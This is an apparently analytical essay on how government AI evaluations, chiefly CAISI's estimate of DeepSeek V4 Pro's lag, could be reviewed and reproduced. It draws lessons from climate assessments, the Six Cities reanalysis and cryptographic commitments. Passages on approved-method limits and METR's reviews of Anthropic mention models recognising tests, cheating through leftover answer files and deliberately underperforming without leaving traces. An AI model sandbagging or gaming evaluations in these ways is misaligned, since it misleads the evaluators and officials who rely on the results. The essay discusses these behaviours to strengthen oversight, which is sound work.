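The reproducibility standard does not override privacy, trade secrets, intellectual property or other confidentiality protections. If one of these prevents an agency from releasing its data and methods, the agency must instead "apply especially rigorous robustness checks" and document them. Only the agency and those it trusts can remove a benchmark or try another statistical method when the data are private, so the agency has to test its own conclusion and report what it tried.

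A reader can do a crude check on the V4 Pro evaluation by averaging the published scores within each domain and then across the five domains. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 7.7 points on this measure, and by 4.0 points without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two benchmarks with non-public tasks. This is not CAISI's method, and the point gap does not convert directly into months, but it suggests that the tests outsiders can't inspect account for much of the gap. CAISI could refit its statistical model without those two benchmarks and publish the result without revealing any private tasks.

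CAISI's GPQA-Diamond result matches DeepSeek's own score, but this doesn't show that the eight-month estimate would hold with different benchmarks. CAISI also held token budgets and scaffolds constant, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't test the estimate's robustness either.

One weakness of the rule is that each agency defines for itself what counts as a robustness check. However, an agency must disclose its specific data sources, quantitative methods and assumptions even when the data are confidential. CAISI therefore could not cite private tasks as a reason not to explain how it weighted the seven benchmarks that V4 Pro was not tested on.

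### The order on "gold standard science"

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. Under the order, science should be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, sceptical of its own assumptions, designed so that evidence could prove it wrong, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results and free of conflicts of interest.

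The order goes further than OMB's guidelines in some ways. It directs agency heads to publish the data, analyses and models behind influential scientific information, including source code, as far as practicable. It also covers influential information that an agency uses, whether or not the agency has published it. An unpublished CAISI test that an agency used to decide an export case could therefore fall under the order but not under the Act. Employees need the agency head's written approval to withhold such models under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal deliberations.

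But the order's exceptions could cover most of what CAISI does. Agencies don't have to publish information when doing so would conflict with policies that protect national security or confidential business information. For agency actions that involve national security or foreign affairs, the agency head decides how far the order applies. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

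Supporters see the order as an overdue response to scientific results that other researchers cannot repeat. *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, by Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "sea-change in national policy". The order cites cases in which agencies allegedly misused evidence. In one, a fisheries agency relied on a worst-case projection of the right whale population that it thought was "very likely" wrong, and a federal appeals court overturned the agency's opinion. The order's scientific principles would suit AI evaluation well. An evaluator that followed them would publish its code and uncertainties, and would report the tests on which a Chinese model did well as prominently as the others.

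The main objection concerns enforcement. Each agency head chooses a senior appointee, normally a political one, to run the process for judging alleged violations and correcting the science. This is the only process allowed unless another law requires otherwise. The appointee may consult scientific experts when setting up the process but doesn't have to.

In *‘Gold Standard Science’ Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts* (Daniel, 2025), Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists points out that agencies created scientific integrity policies mainly to keep political influence out of science. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), replies that officials who represent the people should help direct taxpayer-funded research.

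Kratsios's argument is a good reason for appointees to decide which models CAISI tests, but a poor reason for them to decide whether a test result is correct, which is not up to voters. If a CAISI employee complained that a report exaggerated DeepSeek's weaknesses to please the Commerce Secretary, an appointee chosen by that Secretary would be in charge of the complaint.

### Putting the order into practice

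Guidance issued in June 2025 gave agencies 60 days to report publicly on what they were doing (OSTP, 2025). The Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025), issued in August, put the Deputy Secretary in charge. The department had paused a January 2025 policy that required a scientific integrity officer in each bureau and expected to replace it by the end of the year.

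In its chapter of the plan, NIST promises to update directives, train staff and hold town hall meetings. It proposes to measure, among other things, how many funding announcements discuss the order's principles and what share of peer-reviewed papers come with full public data. Neither measure would show whether an outsider could reproduce a CAISI evaluation, and the chapter doesn't mention CAISI. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, another Commerce agency, planned to revise its information quality guidelines and require inventories of its influential scientific information. NIST made no similar commitment. Daniel found that agencies' plans mostly continued or expanded existing policies, which suggests that the order had less practical effect than its language implied.

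By September 2026, the dispute over political control had widened to research funding. Krieger (2026), in *Three Looming Executive Branch Threats to Science for the Public Good*, criticised a proposed OMB rule that she said would put political appointees in charge of all federal grant decisions. The proposal does not cover official evaluations. The 2025 order has had little visible effect on NIST's rules for published information. NIST's guidelines, updated in July 2026, still rely on OMB's documents from 2002 and 2019 and do not mention the order.

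## Expert review before release, and the record of climate assessments

Because NIST says that it publishes no influential scientific information, OMB's rules on peer review also don't apply to CAISI's evaluations. If NIST decided that the DeepSeek V4 Pro estimate was influential, outside experts would have to review that kind of work before publication, and CAISI would probably have to answer them in writing. Climate science has a long record of such review, including one notorious failure and a 2025 US government report whose authors worked in secret.

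### The 2005 bulletin

OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) tells agencies to have qualified specialists review influential scientific information before releasing it. Reviewers judge the science and leave policy to the agency. They could say whether nine benchmarks support an estimate of eight months, but not whether an eight-month lead justifies tighter export controls. The duties are stricter for highly influential assessments:

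| | Influential information | Highly influential assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise and balance | Required | Required |
| Agency's own scientists as reviewers | Possible if they did not work on the draft | Barred, with a rare exception |
| Conflicts of interest | Agency must check | Agency must check |
| Repeated use of one reviewer | Rotation encouraged | Only if the reviewer is essential |
| Access to data and methods | No specific rule | Enough to understand the data, analysis and assumptions |
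| Public comment | Optional | Whenever feasible and appropriate, with a public meeting |
| Reviewers' report | Published, with their names | Published, with their names and credentials |
| Agency's written response | Encouraged | Required, with reasons |

The agency must name its reviewers but can withhold who made which comment. It must also list planned reviews on its website and update the list every six months, so that people can object to a review plan before the work starts. If another agency later bases a regulation on the assessment, that agency must certify in the official record that it followed these rules.

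OMB uses "balance" to mean a range of scientific views, not representation of every interested party. A panel on V4 Pro would need someone who doubts that a single score can summarise a model as well as someone who uses such scores, but it wouldn't need a member from DeepSeek and another from OpenAI.

Independence would be harder to achieve. OMB wants agencies to look closely at reviewers' ties to affected companies, and many of the people who know how to test advanced models work for those companies or sell services to them. OMB also considers researchers less independent if they help the agency design or carry out a study. Groups that supply CAISI with private benchmarks, such as METR, would therefore be poor choices to review evaluations that use them. Academics with competitive research grants are generally acceptable, even if the grant comes from the agency.

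Besides its national security exemption, OMB exempts time-sensitive health and safety findings. An urgent warning that a model could help someone grow a pathogen might qualify. An agency head can also waive or postpone review for a "compelling rationale", and a postponed review should follow as soon as practicable. The bulletin creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company could not use it to sue CAISI for skipping a review.

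NIST invites public comments on its draft guidance for AI evaluations. But OMB doesn't accept public comment as a substitute for peer review, because the best-qualified experts may not respond.

### How the IPCC reviews its drafts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, opens its drafts to far more people than OMB requires:

1. Volunteer scientists write a first draft from the published literature. Anyone can register to comment by declaring relevant expertise.
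2. The authors revise the draft and send it to experts again, this time along with governments.
3. Each chapter has review editors, who did not write it. They check that the authors have properly considered the comments.
4. The authors record a reply to every comment. After the report comes out, the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies.
5. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to keep it consistent with the chapters.

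For the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors responded to about 78,000 review comments over roughly three years. Because the replies are recorded, an outsider who doubts a conclusion can look up whether a reviewer raised the same objection and judge the authors' answer. CAISI has published nothing comparable about V4 Pro.

### The glacier error

In 2007 the IPCC's report on climate impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. This was badly wrong, because ice that thick can't melt so quickly. The date came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's speculation. In the next sentence, the IPCC predicted that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. Those areas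 seem to come from a 1996 study, which projected that shrinkage by 2350 for all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions.

Reviewers did notice problems. One pointed out that the glaciers could not disappear by 2035 and also cover 100,000 square kilometres in that year. Japan's government asked how certain the claim was. The authors replied that they had made appropriate revisions, but the date remained. Converting units would also have exposed a mistake, because the same passage put the area of the Himalayan glaciers at both 500,000 square kilometres and about three million hectares, which is only 30,000 square kilometres.

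The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010, nearly three years after publication. The claim appeared in neither the summary for policymakers nor the companion volume on physical science, where specialists wrote the glacier chapter. The error still damaged the IPCC's reputation considerably.

The United Nations and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010 the council judged the process successful overall. However, the authors received about 90,000 comments on the full 2007 assessment and, because their schedule was tight, did not always consider them carefully. The council wanted review editors to have more authority and to pick out the most important issues in each chapter. Authors would answer those in detail and the others briefly. It also recommended stricter handling of sources outside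 academic journals and a policy on conflicts of interest.

In 2011 the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting errors. Anyone can report one. The secretariat passes the report to the leaders of the relevant working group, who consult the chapter's authors, and the IPCC publishes a correction if they confirm the mistake. The procedure covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. An AI testing body would also need to distinguish errors from results that have gone out of date. CAISI's figure for V4 Pro would be an error if CAISI had miscalculated the benchmark weights, but only out of date if a new American model had since widened the gap.

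### The suit over the US National Assessment

In 2003 the Competitive Enterprise Institute used the Information Quality Act, which doesn't apply to the IPCC, to challenge a similar American assessment. Congress had ordered regular assessments of how climate change would affect the United States, and a team of government and outside scientists published the first in 2000. The institute objected mainly to the assessment's two climate models, one Canadian and one British. It cited a test by the climatologist Patrick Michaels, who found that the models reproduced past US temperatures no better than random numbers would.

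The institute sued in August 2003 to stop the government from distributing the assessment. It dropped the case in November, after the White House science office posted a notice that the assessment had not been checked against the office's information quality guidelines. That was accurate, since the assessment was older than the guidelines, but the notice did not address whether Michaels was right about the models. The assessment had gone through several rounds of expert review. A published reply to his test would have been much more useful to readers than the notice.

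### The Climate Working Group

The next major dispute was over the EPA's 2009 "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases from motor vehicles endanger public health and welfare. The finding gave the agency its legal basis for regulating those emissions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the EPA relied on assessments by the IPCC, the US Global Change Research Program and the National Research Council, partly because those assessments had gone through rigorous review.

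In March 2025 the Energy Department created a Climate Working Group to produce a different account of the science. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose its five members, all known for doubting mainstream conclusions about climate change: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. According to *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026), emails show that officials assigned the group to supply the EPA with a scientific record for repealing the finding. Officials therefore knew which conclusion they wanted before the assessment began.

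The group submitted its report to the EPA in May. On 29 July the Energy Department released it for public comment as *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, and the EPA cited it heavily that day in a proposal to rescind the finding. *A Critical Review* argued, among other things, that models exaggerate warming and that the benefits of carbon dioxide for crops deserve more weight. The department defended the project as an attempt to start a debate, and a spokesperson promised "a more science-based and less ideological conversation" (Axios, *Battles aren't ending over DOE's contrarian climate science*, 2025).

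More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied on 2 September with a critique of over 400 pages. They accused the group of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies. For example, the group had used a figure from the supplement to a Zeke Hausfather paper to suggest that climate models overestimate warming. Hausfather objected that his paper had found past models predicted warming well, a conflict that a reviewer who knew the paper could have caught in an afternoon.

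The National Academies published their own review on 17 September, only six weeks after announcing it. They examined the evidence accumulated since 2009 instead of going through the group's report line by line. They concluded that the case that emissions harm the public had become stronger.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. This 1972 law requires committees that advise the government to have balanced membership, meet in public and open their records. Wright disbanded the group in early September, and the government argued that the case was moot. It also claimed an exemption for groups that only exchange facts or information with an official.

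Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reports that Judge William Young rejected the claimed exemption on 17 September. He refused to issue an injunction, partly because the plaintiffs had already been able to comment on the report. E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports that by December the government had stopped contesting the violation, and that Young gave it two weeks to hand over the group's records. According to TribLive's *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*, the records indicated that the group had met in secret at least 18 times.

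On 23 January 2026 Young ordered the government to release 19 disputed emails in full. They included the names of people who had reviewed the draft report before publication, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The department had refused to identify these reviewers, but Young held that the public's interest in accountability outweighed their privacy.

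A week later, he entered judgment that the group had been subject to the Act. He treated the release of the documents as the remedy and dismissed the EPA from the case. The Clearinghouse still lists the suit as ongoing. The plaintiffs won the records and a declaration that the department broke the law, but the judge did not rule on whether the group's science was right.

### What happened to the endangerment finding

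The EPA rescinded the finding on 12 February 2026, but not on scientific grounds. The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) argues mainly that the Clean Air Act does not authorise the agency to set vehicle standards in response to global climate change. It adds that such standards would be futile because even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would barely affect global temperatures or sea level. In a footnote, the agency says it is not relying on the Climate Working Group or its report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters".

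Guillén and Chemnick report that environmentalists had warned the EPA that it might lose in court if it did not address the Academies' conclusions. Outside review therefore probably changed the agency's reasons, though it did not change the decision. The EPA has not conceded the science. It still has "concerns" about the 2009 analysis and says it is not adopting the scientific argument "at this time".

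Dropping the report created a new problem for the EPA, which opponents say had drawn on the group's work for its original futility argument and then replaced it with a new analysis in the final rule. Their motion of 29 July 2026 objects that this analysis was "built on previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". Menton (2026) quotes the motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, a blog post that dismisses the complaint as trivial. The EPA says members of the public submitted climate modelling during the comment period and that its own analysis confirmed the results. Even so, the public had no chance to comment on that analysis before the agency relied on it.

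The draft rule had a similar problem. Guillén and Chemnick found that the White House's regulatory office inserted a 30-page appendix on car buyers' preferences into the 63-page economic analysis during the last days of review. The EPA later dropped the appendix. OMB's bulletin exempts such analyses from peer review because they already go through interagency review, which the same White House office runs.

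The repeal is still in court. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) describes two sets of challenges in the federal appeals court in Washington. Seventeen health and environmental groups filed on 18 February, and a coalition including 24 states followed on 19 March. In April, opponents also petitioned the EPA to reconsider and asked the court to delay the main arguments while the agency did so. Johansson's *GHG Standards Repeal* (2026) reports that the court had reached no final decision by early December.

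Like the Energy Department, CAISI works for an administration with a stake in its findings, in this case about Chinese models. Its staff are professional evaluators, not a panel that a cabinet secretary chose for its opinions. But outsiders can't rule out the same kind of political pressure without seeing who reviewed the work and what the reviewers said.

### The cost of delay

A full review of a highly influential assessment could easily take several months, because the agency has to recruit reviewers, take public comments and write a response. An assessment that summarises decades of climate research loses little value in that time, but an AI evaluation can lose most of it. A four-month review, half as long as the lag CAISI was trying to measure, would have delayed its V4 Pro evaluation from May to September, after its report on the newer GLM-5.2.

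OMB acknowledges that review causes delay and tells agencies to weigh thoroughness against timeliness. How much delay matters depends on what the finding is for. Officials often need months to write an export rule, so reviewers could work during that time. A warning that a model can break into hardened company networks should go out immediately.

Good reviewers can also work faster than the IPCC. Dessler and Kopp's group produced its critique in five weeks. UK AISI published its Zero Energy result 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. A ten-day outside check might have fitted into that time, although staff presumably needed some of it to write the report.

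Agencies could also publish first and review afterwards, as OMB allows when an agency head postpones a review. UK AISI and CAISI already called their July report on Kimi K3 a "preliminary assessment". But a preliminary finding can shape a decision long before anyone corrects it, and follow-up work is easy to neglect. CAISI's account of its V4 Pro method, for example, is overdue.

### Reviewing the method once

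A testing body could avoid most of the delay by having experts review its method thoroughly before a model arrives. For each new model, a few reviewers would then check only whether the testers had followed the method and whether the conclusion fitted the results.

OMB's rules already allow for this. The bulletin's example of an exempt health finding is a result from a recent clinical trial that experts adequately reviewed before it began. OMB also advises agencies to get comments on their data and models before they invest in using them. An agency can also propose an alternative review procedure for a "group of reports", which the White House's regulatory office must approve. CAISI could propose one for all its evaluations of Chinese models.

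The IPCC's detailed 2006 guidelines for estimating a country's greenhouse gas emissions went through its usual rounds of review. Developed countries apply the guidelines every year, and international teams of experts check the resulting inventories without reviewing the whole method again each time.

A method review for V4 Pro would have covered the choice of benchmarks, their weights, the agent, the token budgets and the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. The panel could also have required CAISI to chart every result in the suite.

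The quick check would have dealt with problems in this run. Reviewers would have asked how CAISI chose the hacking challenges it gave V4 Pro and could have recalculated the overall score from the task-by-task results.

They wouldn't have to read every transcript. Suppose that 8 of a model's 60 successes are false because it found the answers in a leftover file. If a reviewer reads 20 of the 60 successful transcripts at random, the chance of missing all 8 is

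(40/60) × (39/59) × … × (33/53) ≈ 0.03

or 3%. If only one success is false, the same sample will miss it two times out of three, but one false success also matters much less. Twenty short transcripts are manageable in a few days. Twenty records of a 15-hour attack on a network are not, unless the reviewers use software to find the important passages.

The two checks catch different mistakes, and UK AISI's Zero Energy test shows why both are necessary. Outside experts had reviewed the network's design, but that could not prevent the setup error, because only an inspection of the network the models actually attack can show whether it matches the design.

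### When a new model breaks the method

The obvious objection is that an approved method can stop working as soon as a sufficiently different model arrives. The IPCC published the main update to its 2006 greenhouse gas guidelines 13 years later, whereas CAISI changed its benchmark suite within three months. GPT-6 Astra soon got a perfect score on the newly added ExploitBench, so that benchmark could no longer measure further progress.

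A new model can also undermine a test less visibly, for example by recognising it or by cheating in a way the reviewers never considered. Testers could then follow the approved method perfectly and still get a misleading answer. The approval might even make matters worse, because officials would trust the result more.

The approval should therefore specify when it stops applying. Reasonable limits might include:

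- a score above 90% on any benchmark that contributes to the main conclusion
- a much lower score on new tasks than on older ones of similar difficulty
- a large disagreement between the automatic grader and human graders on a sample of answers
- frequent remarks by the model that it may be in a test
- any change to the benchmarks, weights or agent
- a pattern of scores that the statistical model fits poorly

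If a result crossed one of these limits, the testing body could still publish it as provisional, but the reviewers would have to re-examine the affected part of the method. The panel should set the numerical limits in advance, because a testing body in a hurry will be tempted to decide that its method still works.

These limits would have affected V4 Pro, because its mathematics scores were all above 90% and a single ability score fitted its results poorly. If CAISI's results triggered the limits every time, the quick route would never be used. The panel might avoid this by approving each domain separately, so that a problem with the mathematics tests wouldn't delay the hacking result.

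Limits like these also catch only failures that somebody thought of. If a model deliberately underperforms without writing anything suspicious, its results may look ordinary. This danger is greater for reassuring findings than for alarming ones. When a model breaks into a network, the transcript is good evidence that it can do so under those conditions, and reviewers can check it for cheating or leaked answers. When a model fails, the cause might be a weak scaffold, a small budget, a refusal or deliberate underperformance, and the transcript may not show which. A quick check is therefore often enough for a finding that a model can do something dangerous, but a finding that it can't, or that its safeguards will hold, should get a slower review by people who try to prove it wrong.

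Reassuring findings can also be urgent. In June 2026, CAISI's researchers judged Anthropic's safeguards while export controls kept two of the company's models offline. A months-long review would have been very costly for Anthropic and its customers. CAISI could still have published which attacks it tried and how long it spent on them, and set a date for its opinion to expire unless it retested the safeguards.

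## Checking results whose data cannot be published

Publishing the attacks that CAISI tried on Anthropic's safeguards would let sceptics judge how thorough the testing was, but it would also help anyone who wants to defeat those safeguards. Biological and hacking tests raise the same problem, because the answer key to a question about growing a pathogen could help an attacker. Even a harmless task becomes less useful as a test once it is public, since developers can train their models on it. But if the tasks stay hidden, the public can't tell a hard test from a faulty one.

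American regulators faced a similar conflict in the 1990s, when critics wanted to check two air pollution studies whose authors had promised participants confidentiality.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults in the northeastern and midwestern United States for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 it reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. Two years later, a study using American Cancer Society (ACS) data on 552,138 adults found a difference of 17%. Both studies linked the higher death rates to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across.

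In 1997 the EPA used the two studies to support new limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress wanted to see the data, and some argued that any data produced with federal money should be public. Critics also suspected that the studies had not fully accounted for smoking and inactivity, and that a few years of pollution measurements could not represent decades of exposure.

Harvard and the ACS kept the records private but asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent reanalysis. HEI typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from makers of vehicles and engines, so neither the regulator nor the industry could easily dismiss it as the other's creature. Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes the procedure:

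1. HEI's board appointed a nine-member expert panel. It excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies, but included Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, who had both published criticisms of this research.
2. The panel held a competition, which drew 13 teams. It checked the best ones for advocacy on the new limits, close ties to the original authors, and authorship of the EPA's own review of the science. It recommended a team from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski, and HEI's board approved the choice.
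3. An agreement gave the team the original data, which it had to keep on a secure computing facility and later return or dispose of.
4. The team presented its plan for public comment in April 1998.
5. Auditors checked a sample of the original data. The team then repeated the published calculations and tried other methods.
6. A separate HEI panel reviewed the results. The original authors could answer questions and publish comments, but took no part in the reanalysis.

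The repeated calculations came out very close to the originals:

| Study | Difference in fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Original relative risk | Reanalysed relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 18.6 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| ACS | 24.5 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

Reproducing the results in this way could not show which study was closer to the truth. If risk rises by the same proportion with each extra microgram, the reanalysed figures imply about 14% more deaths per 10 micrograms in the Six Cities data and 7% in the ACS data. With only six cities in the smaller study, chance could explain much of that gap.

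The robustness checks were more informative. Adding variables such as physical activity and marital status made little difference. The link between particles and deaths weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, or for the similarity of neighbouring cities. In the Six Cities data, it weakened substantially when the team allowed for the decline in pollution during the study, but it remained positive and statistically significant. The team also found that a measurement fault had inflated the ACS sulphate readings by about 50%, and correcting them raised the estimated risk slightly.

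Critics therefore learned how much their objections affected the result without seeing anyone's medical history. OMB's rule on confidential data also calls for robustness checks, but lets the agency run them itself. HEI's checks were much more convincing because outsiders chose and ran them. But the process took more than three years, from Harvard's request in April 1997 to the report in July 2000.

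### Laws that demanded the data

In October 1998, before HEI had finished its reanalysis, Congress passed a spending bill with a provision from Senator Richard Shelby that made data from federally funded research available under the Freedom of Information Act. OMB then limited the Shelby Amendment to data behind published findings that an agency had used in developing an action with the force of law, and it protected trade secrets and personal information. The amendment did not apply retroactively to the Six Cities records. It covers research by grant recipients such as universities, so it could apply to a benchmark that a university builds with a federal grant, but not to tests that CAISI runs itself.

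The dispute continued after the reanalysis. In 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes how EPA administrator Scott Pruitt later revived the charge of "secret science". In January 2021 the EPA issued a rule that gave less weight to important studies if outsiders could not get the data on how harm varied with dose. Supporters thought nobody should have to obey expensive regulations based on evidence that could not be independently checked. Opponents replied that the rule would push aside some of the best research on human health, because medical records are confidential.

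The rule lasted less than a month. On 27 January, Judge Brian Morris of the federal court in Montana held that the EPA had wrongly put it into force without the usual delay. He vacated it on 1 February at the new administration's request. The EPA had relied on its power to manage its own procedures, which did not cover a rule of this kind. The court did not decide whether discounting confidential data is a good idea.

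Discounting AI test results because the tasks are private would often be a mistake. Officials who did so when judging DeepSeek V4 Pro would have relied less on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 and more on the public benchmarks that developers can most easily train on.

Researchers can also check a result by repeating the study with different data. Harvard Magazine reports that in 2017 researchers revisited the air pollution question with Medicare data, which are more widely available, and found that fine particles raised death rates even below the national limits. Similarly, a laboratory that doubts a PortBench result could write its own programming tasks and see whether V4 Pro still trails.

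### Showing part of the test

The easiest step is to publish a few sample tasks with complete logs, which would show readers what the model had to do, which tools it had and how the grader marked it. The ARC Prize Foundation already publishes some ARC-AGI-2 tasks and keeps others private. Readers have to trust that the samples resemble the hidden tasks, which is harder if the testing body chose them. Publishing a task also makes it useless for future testing. For a biological test, the body could publish a version about a harmless organism, though that version might be easier.

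A body can also publish the whole test when it retires it. LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly replaces its questions, holds back the newest ones and releases them later. Outsiders can then look for wrong answer keys and, if the logs survive, regrade old results. They would still have to trust that the current test is as sound as the old one. CAISI could publish PortBench once it has a successor, perhaps in a year. Finding an error then could not undo an export rule that officials had already written, but knowing that it would eventually publish the test would give CAISI a good reason to check its tasks carefully.

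The main drawback of retiring tests is that the body has to write replacements. A new test may also be harder or easier than the old one, so the body should run several models on both before comparing scores across them. Tests about pathogens or unpatched software flaws may never be safe to publish, even after they are retired.

### Letting outside reviewers in

A trusted team can see material that the public can't. For V4 Pro, such a team could recalculate the overall score, inspect PortBench's grading, and publish how the eight-month lag changes when each benchmark is left out. It could also rerun the tests on V4 Pro. This would provide the strongest evidence of any option here, because the team could find faulty tasks as well as faulty arithmetic. UK AISI and CAISI test some models jointly, but no team independent of both appears to have rechecked a finding from either.

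The closest recent example involves a company's claims about itself, not a government's findings. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was redacted for the public. The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) as low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

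So METR and a public reader could both accept the "low" rating but disagree about how much to rely on the monitoring. The disagreement matters because the next model may not have the same capability limits.

METR's later work on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research offers a second example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly called the speed-up significant but less than 2 times. Anthropic's internal report gave a central estimate only slightly under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. "Less than 2" is accurate for 1.97, but "about 2" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had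 been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The value of these reviews also depends on the terms of access. For the October review, METR worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. But if a company can veto reviews, outsiders may never learn about the ones it blocks.

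METR had much deeper access for its November assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team spent just over eleven weeks inside the company, doing the work of about 2.5 full-time employees. That is roughly half a year of work for one person, far less than the Six Cities reanalysis took. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

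HEI's terms were much better for readers, because HEI protected the participants' confidentiality but committed to describing every method, analysis and result in public. An outside review of CAISI could work the same way. The agreement would list what the reviewers must withhold, such as the text of hidden tasks and the details of working attacks. CAISI could not remove anything else, including a recalculation that embarrassed it.

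Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a field can't develop safety standards by relying on expert judgement that outsiders can't examine. She is right that standards need public evidence. But for a single urgent finding, a second opinion that outsiders can't examine is still better than none, provided the reviewers are independent. METR took no payment from Anthropic but still faced possible conflicts of interest. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer there, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that companies might deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. A reviewer of official evaluations would be freer to criticise if someone other than the testing body appointed and paid it.

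### Bringing the analysis to the data

Secure remote access lets outsiders analyse data without taking a copy. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this purpose. In a typical use of its main tool, PySyft, the data owner gives a researcher made-up data in the same format as the real data. She writes her analysis and sends the code to the owner, who checks it and runs it on the real data. She gets back only the result.

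With this arrangement, a critic could submit code to CAISI's server to recalculate V4 Pro's score without PortBench, and she would never see a PortBench task. She would still have to trust that the server held the real logs and ran her code unchanged. Remote access also makes faulty tasks hard to find, since finding them usually requires reading them.

The owner has to watch for leaks. If a researcher asks how many tasks mention a certain chemical, then repeats the question with one task left out, she learns whether that task mentions it. The owner can restrict such questions, but could use the same power to block an analysis it finds embarrassing. Publishing a list of refused requests, with reasons, would make this misuse harder to hide.

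NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research into evaluations where the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. It includes no commitment to give outsiders access to CAISI's own results. CAISI had not announced any evaluation done this way by early December.

Another option is to give the hidden test to a neutral host. NIST does this in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of hidden tests it launched in July 2026. One party supplies an unpublished dataset and a task, another supplies a model, and NIST runs the model on the dataset. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), NIST promises a public leaderboard with the scores and their uncertainty. Outsiders have to trust NIST and the data's supplier to keep the test data secret.

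AITE is still small. It started with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do as well on other tasks. Developers also still have to hand over their models, although NIST protects submissions as "controlled unclassified information", a category for sensitive government material.

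NIST is a reasonable neutral host when a vendor tests its own product, but not when the dispute is over a CAISI evaluation, because CAISI is part of NIST. A Chinese developer would have more reason to trust a host outside the Commerce Department, such as a university or a foreign measurement institute. CAISI could deposit PortBench with such a host and let it rerun V4 Pro, whose weights are public. Rerunning the closed American models would be harder because their developers would also have to agree.

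### Commitments and proofs

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. In a commitment scheme, the testing body adds a long random number to each hidden task and publishes a hash of the two together before the test. The random number prevents anyone from recovering a short question by guessing its wording and comparing hashes. When the body later reveals the task and the random number, anyone can recalculate the hash. If it matches the published hash, the body has not changed the task.

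Commitments can also prevent a body from choosing flattering samples:

1. The body publishes hashes of all 400 tasks, the grading code and, after the test, the logs.
2. A public lottery drawn after the test picks 30 tasks.
3. The body reveals those tasks with their logs, and outsiders check the hashes and regrade the answers.

If 40 of the 400 tasks were faulty, the chance that all 30 revealed tasks would be sound is

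(360/400) × (359/399) × … × (331/371) ≈ 0.04

or 4%. Outsiders would therefore very probably see at least one faulty task, though they would still have to recognise the fault. The body would use up 30 tasks, and the hashing itself costs almost nothing. A hash published in advance could also have backed up CAISI's claim that it chose its benchmarks before testing V4 Pro. The lottery would suit PortBench well. It would not suit a set of pathogen questions, because it might pick a dangerous one. A cleared outside reviewer could inspect the chosen questions instead.

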